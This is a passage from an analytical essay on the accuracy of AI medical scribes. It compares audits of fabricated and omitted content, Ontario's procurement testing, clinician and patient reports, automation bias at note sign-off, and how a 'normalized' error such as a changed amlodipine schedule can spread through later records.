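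| Fox and colleagues | 565, from mock and invented consultations | AI models, with clinicians checking samples | A confirmed error in 31.3% of notes |

Because the notes averaged 29 sentences each, the 1.47% rate amounts to about four fabricated sentences for every ten notes, though it looks far better than the other results. If each of the 191 fabricated sentences had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained one. The omissions come to nearly four sentences per note, although the doctors considered only one in six of them major.

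Asgari and colleagues, whose work Fox and colleagues describe as vendor-affiliated, also compared 18 versions of their system. With one version, 25 notes contained 4 major fabrications. A later version with a different prompt had 1 major fabrication, while a version that first broke the transcript into separate facts had 25. The 1.47% average includes versions the developers would never have released.

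Taylor's audit found 32% and Fox's found 31.3%, but they assessed notes differently, so the similar figures don't necessarily confirm each other. Taylor's physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and applied their own judgment, whereas Fox's models compared each note with a transcript. A physician who didn't remember a detail couldn't report that it was missing. The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had asked.

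Still, Taylor's audit has the advantage of using real visits. The physicians found omissions in 18% of notes and fabrications in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had wrongly included something from the conversation or attributed it to the wrong person. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

The mix of errors also depends on the method. Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one of Biro's products and 54% for the other, but only 23.1% of the findings in Fox's audit. Fox's panel confirmed 6.1% of suspected omissions and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, partly because deciding that something should have been in a note takes more judgment. The lower share of omissions therefore doesn't show that newer scribes leave less out. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to Taylor's 18%.

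A low omission count could mean that a scribe kept the unusual details or that the reviewers thought any it left out were too minor to count. The patient's reason for taking amlodipine every other day might seem minor to a reviewer who doesn't have to decide on her next prescription.

### How accurate are notes that people write?

A scribe that makes errors could still write better notes than a tired doctor working from memory. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a comparison by the Veterans Health Administration, which cares for US military veterans. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know who or what had written each note, scored them for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization.

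The human notes scored higher in all five cases. In a case of back pain, they averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3, The Hospitalist reports. According to NEJM Clinician, the difficult recordings included two with accented speakers, one with background noise, and one in which both people wore masks. But the clinicians who wrote the human notes worked from the same recordings.

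The Gold Coast trial got the opposite result. Memon and colleagues report that one clinician scored all 18 pairs of notes, giving the AI notes an average of 37.1 out of 40 and the doctors' notes 34.6. The doctors had written their notes during ordinary clinics, while the clinicians in the Veterans study worked from a recording. People may write better notes from a recording than between patients.

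The scores may not be very reliable. Both comparisons used versions of the same rating scale, and Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on that scale had a correlation of only 0.07. Quality scores also don't measure how many statements in a note were false. If a scribe replaced an unusual dose with a common one in a fluent note, the note might lose a point for accuracy, or none if the rater missed the error.

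Studies that compare doctors' notes with what happened in the visit show that the notes doctors write themselves are far from perfect. In the Regenstrief Institute's *Study finds that issues patients raise during medical appointments often don't appear* (2024), researchers recorded primary care appointments at five Veterans clinics, and nearly half of the notes contained information that wasn't in the transcript. That information isn't necessarily false, because a clinician can see a rash or look up an old test result without mentioning it.

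The omissions are easier to interpret. When the clinician raised a psychological or social issue, 92% of the notes included it, compared with 45% when the patient raised it. Clinicians generally ask about what they expect to matter, so what patients volunteer may often be less expected. If so, doctors filter out some atypical details themselves, and a scribe that recorded more of what patients volunteered would be an improvement even if it made other errors.

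In Berdahl and colleagues' study of emergency physicians, observers could confirm only about half of the recorded examinations. But the observers weren't physicians and may have missed some details or interactions (Medical Xpress, 2019), so the notes may have been more accurate than that figure suggests.

Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes average at least one error and four omissions, and they conclude that the best versions of their software made fewer major errors. The estimate came from another study, which didn't grade errors by their effect on patient safety, so the comparison favors the software by counting only its major errors but human errors of every kind. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, the same reviewers assessed both kinds of note and reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

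A fair comparison would have reviewers apply one standard to AI scribes' notes and doctors' own notes for the same visits, without knowing who or what wrote each note. It would include signed notes as well as scribes' drafts, because comparing a draft with a doctor's finished note would be uneven. It would also need a record of what the clinician saw and did, since audio can't confirm a silent examination.

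A method that predates AI scribes would meet much of this need. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues had actors pose as patients, visit 36 physicians and secretly record the visits, then compared the recordings with 105 notes. A new version could randomly assign physicians to use a scribe or write their own notes, and give some of the actors an unusual detail to mention, such as a tablet taken every other day. Researchers could then compare how often that detail reached the signed record with and without a scribe.

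### Which way the errors went

The categories in the other audits, like the four classes that Biro and colleagues used, don't show whether an error made the note more typical or less typical. Taylor and colleagues used inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. Asgari and colleagues divided hallucinations into fabrications, negations, and errors of context or cause. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* has separate categories for numbers and medication names, but a wrong number can be more usual or less usual than the right one.

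The nearest thing to a report on direction is the impression of some Gold Coast staff that their scribe favored particular diagnoses.

Taylor's published examples include errors toward what is usual and errors away from it. One note included a wrong instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, much like the "Continue tacrolimus" error. Another recorded an ovarian adenoma when the diagnosis was a thecoma or fibroma, which are rarer tumors. A third replaced a conditional instruction about continuing a medicine with "take for one month". All three errors probably made the note more ordinary. But other notes recorded an ECG as an echocardiogram, which is a less common test, listed methadone for a patient who wasn't taking it, and included advice to increase a dose if symptoms improved. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate severity, so their proportions don't show which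 direction is more common.

The findings from the August 2026 audit allow a rough first count of normalization. Fox and colleagues used software to sort most of them into 17 groups by type of mistake. From their names and examples alone, three groups appear to contain mainly normalization: false denials of swelling or redness (16 findings), urgent warnings downgraded to routine follow-up (10), and invented counselling or negative history (20). Together they hold 46 of the 618 findings, about 7%.

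That percentage isn't an estimate of how common normalization is. The largest group, 111 findings about allergies and medicines, contains errors in both directions, so someone would have to read each finding to identify normalization. Another large group includes invented names, which often have no typical version.

### Recoding the 618 findings

Fox and colleagues have released all 618 findings with quotations from the transcripts, so other researchers could classify them by direction. They would first have to merge findings that describe the same mistake, since an error found by several passes could otherwise be counted several times. They would also need to report how many consultations the errors came from, because all 18 findings that attributed cancer or another illness to the wrong relative came from a single consultation.

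Two clinicians could then judge each error without knowing which version was correct. For the HbA1c error, they would see "7.7%" and "7.0%" in random order, with a short description of the patient, and choose the value they would expect more often in that kind of visit. They could also answer "neither" or "can't tell". Hiding which value came from the transcript would stop them from assuming that the scribe had made the note more typical. For drugs and doses, prescribing data would help check their answers.

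The release doesn't include the notes, because the products' terms restrict republication. The researchers would have to rely on the auditors' descriptions of what the scribes wrote, or produce new notes using the published software and their own vendor accounts. They would also need to look for drug-name errors separately, since the original audit didn't.

The 618 findings may be a poor sample for measuring normalization, because strict review may already have removed much of it. A better test would also classify the candidates from the experiment on review standards. The panel confirmed 134 of them, and the lenient review added 889. If errors that replaced what was said with what is usual made up 30% of the first group and 60% of the second, that would be strong evidence that strict review hides normalization. Similar percentages would suggest that it doesn't.

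The direction of the errors alone still wouldn't show that scribes favor the usual. To show that, the researchers would have to mark the unusual and ordinary statements in the transcripts and compare their rates of confirmed errors. They could do this for 102 of the 142 visits, because the transcripts of the UK and American consultations are public. They should compare doses with doses and symptoms with symptoms, since a long or unfamiliar statement is easier to get wrong even if the scribe doesn't favor the usual.

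## What governments, patients and users have reported

Ontario's government tested AI scribes before recommending them to doctors, and approved 20 products even though each had made at least one error in the tests. Doctors, hospitals and patients have also reported how scribes perform in real visits. Few of these reports include both what people said and what the scribe wrote, so they contain more evidence of errors than of normalization.

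### Two recordings and 20 products

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of AI scribes that doctors there can buy. To get on the list, vendors had to produce notes from the same two recordings of simulated visits. Medical professionals from two Ontario health organizations then checked the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) summarizes their comments on the 20 products that Supply Ontario approved.

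Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a therapy referral or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two visits, and six did so in both.

Some notes contained "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. This invention fits normalization well, because the phrase is standard wording for an examination and also the more common finding. But the evaluators also found notes that recorded anxiety nobody had discussed, which could make a patient look less ordinary.

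The audit doesn't list the wrong drugs, which would be more informative. If all 12 products had replaced a rare drug with the same common one, that would suggest a shared tendency to write what is usual, whereas 12 different drugs would make mishearing a more likely cause. Supply Ontario could help settle this by publishing the notes along with the scripts.

The audit's percentages are shares of products, so a doctor can't use them to estimate how often a note will be wrong. The wrong drug appeared in notes from 12 of the 20 products (60%), but each product processed two recordings, so the error could have been in anywhere from 12 to 24 of the 40 notes. All the notes also came from the same two conversations, so a single drug name that was hard to hear could have caused the error in all 12 products.

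The products may also have done worse than their notes suggest. Vendors ran the recordings through their own software and sent in the results, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The auditor points out that without a live demonstration, a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the note.

Accuracy had little influence on which products Supply Ontario approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. A vendor needed 371 points in total but had no minimum for accuracy, so it could score zero on accuracy and still be approved. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

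Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, think the headlines about hallucinations missed the main problem. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, they argue that Supply Ontario relied too much on vendors' claims about their own products. They add that journalists found one approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who didn't exist.

### How the province and doctors replied

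Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy more weight, arguing that the scored criteria and mandatory requirements together gave it enough. However, vendors met the mandatory requirements, including that the product wrote comprehensive notes, by declaring that they complied.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told reporters that the errors occurred only in testing and that doctors always review the notes, according to a Canadian Press story published by CJME. The errors the audit found did come from testing, but the province then approved the products that made them.

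Others objected that the tests were out of date. In Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026), the emergency physician Henry Li says that the tests took place in 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. The consultant Will Falk makes the same point in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). But participants at a meeting described in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) said the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. The approved list took effect in April 2025, so the tests were probably at least a year old when the audit appeared in May 2026.

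This is a good reason not to apply Ontario's figures to current products. But Fox and colleagues still found wrong drugs and invented findings in notes that scribes wrote in August 2026.

Li and Falk also objected that the tests left out the doctor's review. A doctor would have corrected some of these drafts. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician at North York General Hospital, told Glauser that a scribe had recorded a patient as abstaining from alcohol when the patient had two drinks a week. Haque corrected the note immediately. The error may be normalization, because notes often say that a patient doesn't drink, but having two drinks a week isn't unusual either.

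The tests don't show how many errors a doctor would have missed, because the evaluators were assigned to find mistakes, while a doctor between appointments has other work to do. The approved scribes also didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had checked a note. The auditor recommended such a step, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether it was feasible.

### What doctors reported from real visits

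Neither objection applies to feedback from doctors who use scribes, because these doctors have read the drafts from real visits. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* analyzed comments that doctors at a large American hospital system typed into the Abridge app between June 2024 and October 2025. The 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 visits and left 467 comments.

The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings. They removed 77 comments in groups unrelated to safety, such as one-word praise, then sorted the remaining 390 again.

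| Subject of the complaints | Comments |
|---|---|
| Wording, names, pronouns and formatting | 95 |
| Drug names, doses and instructions | 72 |
| Details specific to sleep medicine | 67 |
| Missing or wrong history, diagnosis or plan | 60 |
| Missing parts of discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 |
| Statements or conditions attributed to the wrong person, and wrong past diagnoses | 37 |

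Some of the complaints about drugs concerned tapering, in which a patient reduces a dose in steps. Doctors said that the scribe's instructions for this weren't detailed enough, and a summary written by GPT-4o describes dosing instructions as often "overly generalized". This could be a form of normalization. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 15 mg of sertraline this week, 10 mg next week and 5 mg the week after. A note that says "taper sertraline as directed" would contain no wrong number, but it would omit the unusual doses. The study doesn't quote the notes, so we don't know whether this happened.

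Leaving out context can also make a decision look routine. Doctors complained that the scribe omitted surgical options, their risks and benefits, and what the patient had decided. A patient might accept an operation only after hearing that a safer treatment would probably fail, but the note might record only the operation and the patient's agreement.

The number of comments is a poor measure of how often errors occur. Fewer than 1% of visits led to a comment, but when Taylor and colleagues asked doctors at another health system to rate drafts, the doctors reported problems in 32% of them. The two groups differed in other ways, but a gap that large suggests doctors rarely report the problems they notice. The researchers themselves point out that a doctor may correct an error without mentioning it.

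A few doctors also wrote most of the comments. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any, and one wrote 151. The comments about sleep medicine seem to come largely from one specialist, so they don't show that scribes are worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. The complaints about drugs are more widespread. When the researchers counted at most ten comments from each doctor, 21 of the remaining 101 were about drug names, doses and plans.

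In a separate survey, the researchers analyzed 428 responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other vendors' scribes. Some said the software prevented the mistakes and typos they made when typing and listening at the same time. Others had seen it invent diagnoses and examination findings or record vaccinations incorrectly.

Feedback probably misses normalization more often than other errors, because doctors can report only the errors they notice, and usual-looking ones are easier to miss. Suppose a scribe makes 100 dose errors, half turning a usual dose into a strange one and half turning a strange dose into a usual one. If doctors notice, report and correct 40 of the strange-looking doses and 10 of the usual-looking ones, 80% of the reported errors will look strange, but 80% of the errors left in the signed notes will look usual.

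### What health services have measured

Health services that have introduced scribes have mostly published results about time and satisfaction, though they could also check the notes against recordings. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an evaluation of the scribe Tortus at nine NHS sites in London, including a family practice, an emergency department and the ambulance service. HTN's *GOSH shares study into AI scribe pilot across nine London NHS sites* (2025) reports that the evaluation covered more than 17,000 patient encounters.

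At five of the sites, observers timed what clinicians did before and after they started using the scribe. Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits* reports that the time clinicians spent interacting directly with patients rose by 23.5%. Tortus, which supplied the software, kept it unchanged throughout the study, so the results all apply to one version. This avoids part of the problem in Ontario, where nobody could say how well the test results applied to the products doctors were using by then.

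The evaluators also used the Sheffield Assessment Instrument for Letters, an 18-point checklist of good practice in written communication. Like other quality scores, it could easily miss cases where the scribe had replaced the patient's dose with the usual one.

Oxford University Hospitals tried four products between July and November 2025. Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time for 87% of users* (2026) reports that almost 70% of participants rated the quality of dictation as good or excellent. Such ratings cannot reflect errors that users did not notice.

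The largest program is in Canada, where a national agency paid for scribe licences for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that these clinicians have used scribes in more than 11.5 million encounters and that about 90% of the clinicians found the tool valuable. If a scribe replaced an unusual dose with a common one in one of every 10,000 encounters, about 1,150 notes would contain the wrong dose, and nearly all the clinicians could still find the tool valuable.

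*Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2025) describes a further evaluation planned at several NHS sites in England, which will examine how scribes change staff's work and whether the expected benefits appear. The evaluation could also measure normalization if some patients let researchers keep the recordings and compare them with the signed notes.

### What patients found in their records

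Patients know what they said, so they can sometimes spot errors that a doctor has missed. Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, began the research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after patients told its local branches that scribes were causing errors in their records. It commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected stories from 44 people who chose to respond to a separate survey.

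One patient, a healthcare professional, found an incorrect diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo, which the patient found very distressing. If staff record such errors as typos, anyone who later searches for problems with scribes won't find them.

Another patient, who has a communication disability, read the AI-generated notes in the NHS app and said they didn't reflect "what I intended to say". This could be normalization, because speech recognition may replace unusual speech with more predictable words. But the doctor may also have misunderstood the patient, and the story doesn't include the words in question. A third person found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is still unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do.

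The poll suggests why patients' complaints are likely to be incomplete. Of the 2,795 respondents who had an appointment in the previous year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of their clinicians probably didn't use one, but patients who find an error can't attribute it to a scribe they don't know about. Of all those polled, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the notes, which many patients may assume already happens.

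Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, draws on a Guardian report to describe more of the cases Healthwatch collected. One patient was led to believe they had demyelination, a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", meaning there was none, but the scribe had dropped the word "null".

The error made the medical content less usual, since most people don't have demyelination, even though it made the wording more usual. "Null" is an odd way to report a negative result, and a model might well treat it as a mistake. The test for normalization applies to clinical content, so this error doesn't count, although the same tendency toward familiar wording may have caused it.

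In another case, the note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, a common antidepressant, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. This resembles the "Continue tacrolimus" error, but Stanciuc doesn't say whether the patient was taking Prozac. If another doctor had prescribed it, the scribe could have found it in the patient's record and added a plausible sentence.

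Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, but Stanciuc doesn't name either drug. The names would be enough to tell which one doctors prescribe more often, and Healthwatch could publish them without identifying the patient.

### Why harm is hard to find

Officials in Ontario say they have received no reports of patient harm linked to the use of scribes by roughly 5,000 doctors there, according to *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a page from the law firm Gluckstein. This is some evidence that scribes have not caused obvious harm, such as a patient collapsing after taking a drug that no doctor meant to prescribe. It is much weaker evidence that normalization has caused no harm, because nobody can report that harm until they discover that an ordinary-looking entry was wrong.

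Suppose the invented patient who takes amlodipine every other day gets a new prescription based on the note that says "daily". She follows the label, becomes dizzy and falls. The doctor who treats her sees a normal dose of a drug that can cause dizziness, and records the fall as a side effect. The record is consistent, so nothing in it would lead anyone to blame the scribe.

Researchers could look for such cases without waiting for complaints. A few days after a visit, they could ask patients how they take each medicine and what they told the doctor, then compare the answers with the signed note. Patients sometimes misremember, so researchers would need a recording to settle disagreements.

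## Why clinicians miss normalized content, and where it goes next

Every normalized entry in a signed note got past a clinician who was supposed to check it. Clinicians catch many of a scribe's mistakes, but the ordinary-looking ones are probably the hardest to notice. After sign-off, other people and software treat the remaining mistakes as fact.

### Checking a draft against memory

Suppose the doctor who saw the invented patient taking amlodipine every other day opens the draft note at the end of the afternoon, twelve visits later. She has to read the draft and compare it with what she remembers of the conversation. The table gives three mistakes the draft might contain.

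| Draft | Mistake | What the doctor needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine 500 mg every other day | The dose is 100 times too high | Knowledge of the drug |
| Amlodipine 5 mg daily | She takes it every other day | A memory of what she said |
| Amlodipine 5 mg every other day | Her dizziness, the reason for the schedule, is missing | A memory of what she said, with nothing in the draft to prompt it |

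A doctor who had never met the patient could catch the 500 mg, but only someone who remembers the visit can catch "daily". Like the scribe, the doctor's memory may replace what was said with what is usual. The doctor has seen hundreds of patients who take amlodipine every day, so if the memory of this patient's visit has faded, "daily" will seem right. This is an inference from how memory generally works, and nobody seems to have measured the effect when doctors sign off on notes.

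Reading a draft may also leave a weaker memory than writing a note. Chen, Leung and Bajra, in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, cite early evidence that people who write with a language model remember less of the text and feel less ownership of it. A doctor can approve a draft that says "daily" without recalling the schedule, which typing it would require.

Scribes are also right most of the time, which encourages trust. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, only about one draft in 19 contained a potentially serious error. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) quotes a warning from Australia's health safety commission that clinicians who use scribes are susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

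The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

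Those radiologists had the image in front of them, while a doctor who checks a note from memory has less to compare it with. But rating a mammogram is a difficult judgment, and a doctor who clearly remembers a patient's words may be harder to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested whether fluent text strengthens automation bias.

The idea that a plausible error is harder to see than an absurd one is still mostly an argument. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* makes it for eye clinics, with the example of a draft that recommends a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who needs one in three months. A doctor could easily accept that draft. But the paper's study mainly captured obvious discrepancies, so it didn't measure how often doctors miss the less obvious ones.

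### Experiments with known errors

The direct way to measure how well sign-off catches errors would be to plant errors in scribes' drafts and count how many of them clinicians correct before signing. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. In tests on other medical text, detection rates vary widely with the errors and the task.

The highest detection rates come from radiology. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who seeded 200 reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while less senior radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%. These rates are probably higher than at an ordinary sign-off, because the readers' only task was to find errors, and they could spot a spelling mistake without knowing anything about the patient.

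Clinicians did much worse with errors that a language model had made by itself. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians edited AI summaries of medical text and could check the source. Without help, they removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. A tool that flagged suspect sentences raised this to 56%. These figures are preliminary because the clinicians were co-authors and the tasks came from benchmarks. The clinicians may also have left some hallucinated sentences alone because they considered them acceptable.

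*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first marked passages that contained errors. GPT-5 then searched for more, and medical experts judged 834 passages, most of them disputed. The first readers had marked only about one in six of the passages that an expert considered wrong.

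That fraction exaggerates how much the readers missed. Nearly half of the 834 passages were in the set because GPT-5 alone had flagged them, and the experts saw comments pointing to the supposed errors. But the result still supports Cecil and Freedman's main point, that people often overlook a wrong claim in a mostly correct text, such as a typical scribe's draft.

The closest result for scribes comes from a vendor's preprint that Fox and colleagues cite. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have flagged much that a reasonable doctor would accept.

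None of these tests compares ordinary-looking errors with odd ones. To do that, doctors could see actors posing as patients, then sign the draft notes a few hours later. One actor would mention taking a tablet every other day. Half the drafts would say "daily" and the other half "every third day". Both are off by one day, but only "daily" is usual. If doctors corrected "every third day" much more often than "daily", that would show that ordinary-looking errors are harder to catch. A third version could leave out a symptom the actor mentioned, such as dizziness, to test whether doctors notice omissions.

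### What an unedited note means

Health systems can easily measure how much clinicians edit, so editing often stands in for review. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, the vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the 7,545 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 of these notes (14.9%) unchanged.

A note may be unedited because a physician read it carefully and found it correct, or because nobody read it. If the 143 unedited notes were typical drafts that nobody had read, about eight would contain a potentially serious error, given the pilot's rate of 5.3% (143 × 0.053 = 7.6). If physicians had read all 143 closely and found them correct, almost none would. Checking a sample of unedited notes against recordings would show which estimate is closer.

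Heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean a draft was bad, either. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. Yet they gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score. They must have made many of their changes for reasons other than the errors the survey asked about, such as style or the conventions of their specialty. Across all physicians, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

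*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, had similar results. Of the 141 doctors who used scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, but 41% said they corrected nearly all of it.

The number of words changed is also a poor measure of whether a doctor fixed the important errors. Changing "daily" to "every other day" replaces one word and adds two, which is 1% of a 300-word note. A doctor who rewrote a clumsy paragraph but missed this error would seem to have reviewed the note more thoroughly than one who corrected only the error.

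*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes from a Californian health system. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests or other orders, 27.3% involved medicines and 25.9% involved diagnoses. Only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded, often by softening it, as when "due to" became "likely due to". Without recordings, the researchers couldn't tell whether scribes rarely overstated certainty or clinicians rarely noticed when scribes did.

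Some edits made the notes more ordinary than the drafts. Clinicians changed "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc" and "she's doing okay" to "patient reports stable condition". They also removed or rewrote clauses such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". The disc edit may be a correction if the doctor had seen the scan and knew the disc was only bulging. But if a patient had changed her thyroid tablets because of her belief, deleting it would remove her reason from the note. Clinicians can therefore introduce normalized content when they review a draft before signing it, as well as fail to remove what is already there.

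*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the same health system, who described the errors they catch. They had found misspelled names of less common drugs, a spouse's transplant in a patient's history, and a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy orders. Most of these errors would surprise any reader who knew the patient.

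Clinicians also caught some errors that look ordinary. One reported saying "possibly this" and finding it in the draft as a definite statement. Another prescribed medicines for an overactive bladder, and the scribe made them look like treatment for recurrent urinary infections. In both cases, the scribe misrepresented the clinician's own reasoning. The clinicians may have noticed because they remember their own reasoning better than a patient's passing remark about a tablet, but this is a guess.

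### Whether a discrepancy is an error

A clinician who notices a discrepancy may still decide it isn't an error, and another clinician may disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts to decide which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, and their agreement was only slight to fair.

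Researchers usually report agreement as a coefficient where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. "Slight to fair" conventionally means between 0 and 0.4. Other studies have measured agreement on related tasks. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 12 radiologists looked for errors in reports. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, three raters looked for errors in psychiatric notes that an AI had rewritten for patients.

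| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Abou Mrad and colleagues | Which flags on urology consultations were meaningful | Slight to fair |
| *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* | Errors in radiology reports | 0.02 to 0.66, depending on the pair |
| *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* | Errors in rewritten psychiatric notes | 0.64 |
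| Cecil and Freedman | Errors in chatbot answers, judged by pairs of medical experts | 0.05 |

The coefficient is only 0.05, even though the experts gave the same answer for 92 of 114 passages (81%), because chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. They judged about 89% of the passages to be wrong, and two people who did that at random would agree 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² = 0.80). With so few correct passages in the set, the test could hardly show whether the experts could tell correct passages from wrong ones.

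A clinician's judgment of the same omission can also change. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the audit by Fox and colleagues, a clinician graded ten missing facts that software had rated critical. Working quickly and without seeing the software's reasoning, the clinician agreed that one was critical. After reading the reasoning, the clinician agreed about six, and considered all ten worth including in the note. The paper attributes half of the gap to details of the consultation that the fast review had not considered. A doctor who signs notes in a hurry could undervalue missing facts in the same way, although the clinician in the paper may also have deferred to the software.

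Clinicians may miss some normalized text because it follows conventions they share. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) compared software's flags with clinicians' labels on notes from a public collection. After reviewers settled the disagreements, 75 sentences remained that the software had wrongly flagged as hallucinated. Most were accepted ways of summarizing a visit, including the standard wording for a normal examination. If clinicians are used to reading "lungs clear" as a convention, they have little reason to ask whether anyone listened to the patient's lungs.

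### From one note to the rest of the record

Once the doctor signs "amlodipine 5 mg daily", the next reader has no reason to doubt it. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) lists places where a signed error can end up, including later notes, referrals, orders, billing codes, registries and AI summaries. Copying and pasting already spreads errors through electronic records, and scribes add another source of error. Sorin and Klang offer no data on how often this happens, and they call for studies that follow errors after signing.

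The invented patient shows how one word could spread. Her doctor renews the prescription as 30 tablets a month. She keeps to her own schedule, so they last 60 days, and her refill history makes it look as if she skips half her doses. A referral letter repeats "daily". The cardiologist finds her blood pressure high and doubles the dose, believing that 5 mg a day has failed. She has been taking an average of 2.5 mg a day. At her next visit, these records could make a scribe with access to them even more likely to write "daily". By then several documents agree, but they all depend on the same draft.

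In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested one part of such a chain by having a language model summarize records that contained another model's error. They used records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models wrote notes. One model reworded a passage in each record. In a second version, it also added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record, phrased as an unconfirmed possibility. Another model then summarized both versions, so the researchers could see whether the added diagnosis reached the summary.

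The main model included the added diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the unrelated ones.

A model that normalizes by favoring what is expected should pass along related diagnoses more often than unrelated ones. The main model did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

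Several other results were also null or reassuring:

- The summaries almost always kept the added diagnosis as a possibility and presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. This is far less hardening than Du and colleagues found when models rewrote medical documents.
- AI authorship alone had no detectable effect. When a model reworded existing notes without changing their content, later summaries were about as good as before.
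- Standard quality scores didn't detectably change when a summary picked up an added diagnosis, which is reassuring about the rest of the summary but means that the scores missed the error.

Adding whole AI-written summaries to the record made later summaries slightly worse. When AI summaries made up half of the record, the later summaries' rated accuracy was 0.4 to 0.5 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied or standard text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to what the AI summaries contained rather than to AI having written them.

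A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported possibilities. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change treatment. The sample is too small for a reliable rate, but it suggests that even a hedged error can affect care.

The experiment covered a single step, used hospital records rather than scribes' notes, and tested errors that added information. Normalization usually replaces information, which could make its errors spread more easily. A model can leave out an added diagnosis if nothing else in the record supports it. But if "daily" is the only schedule recorded for amlodipine, a faithful summary will repeat it.

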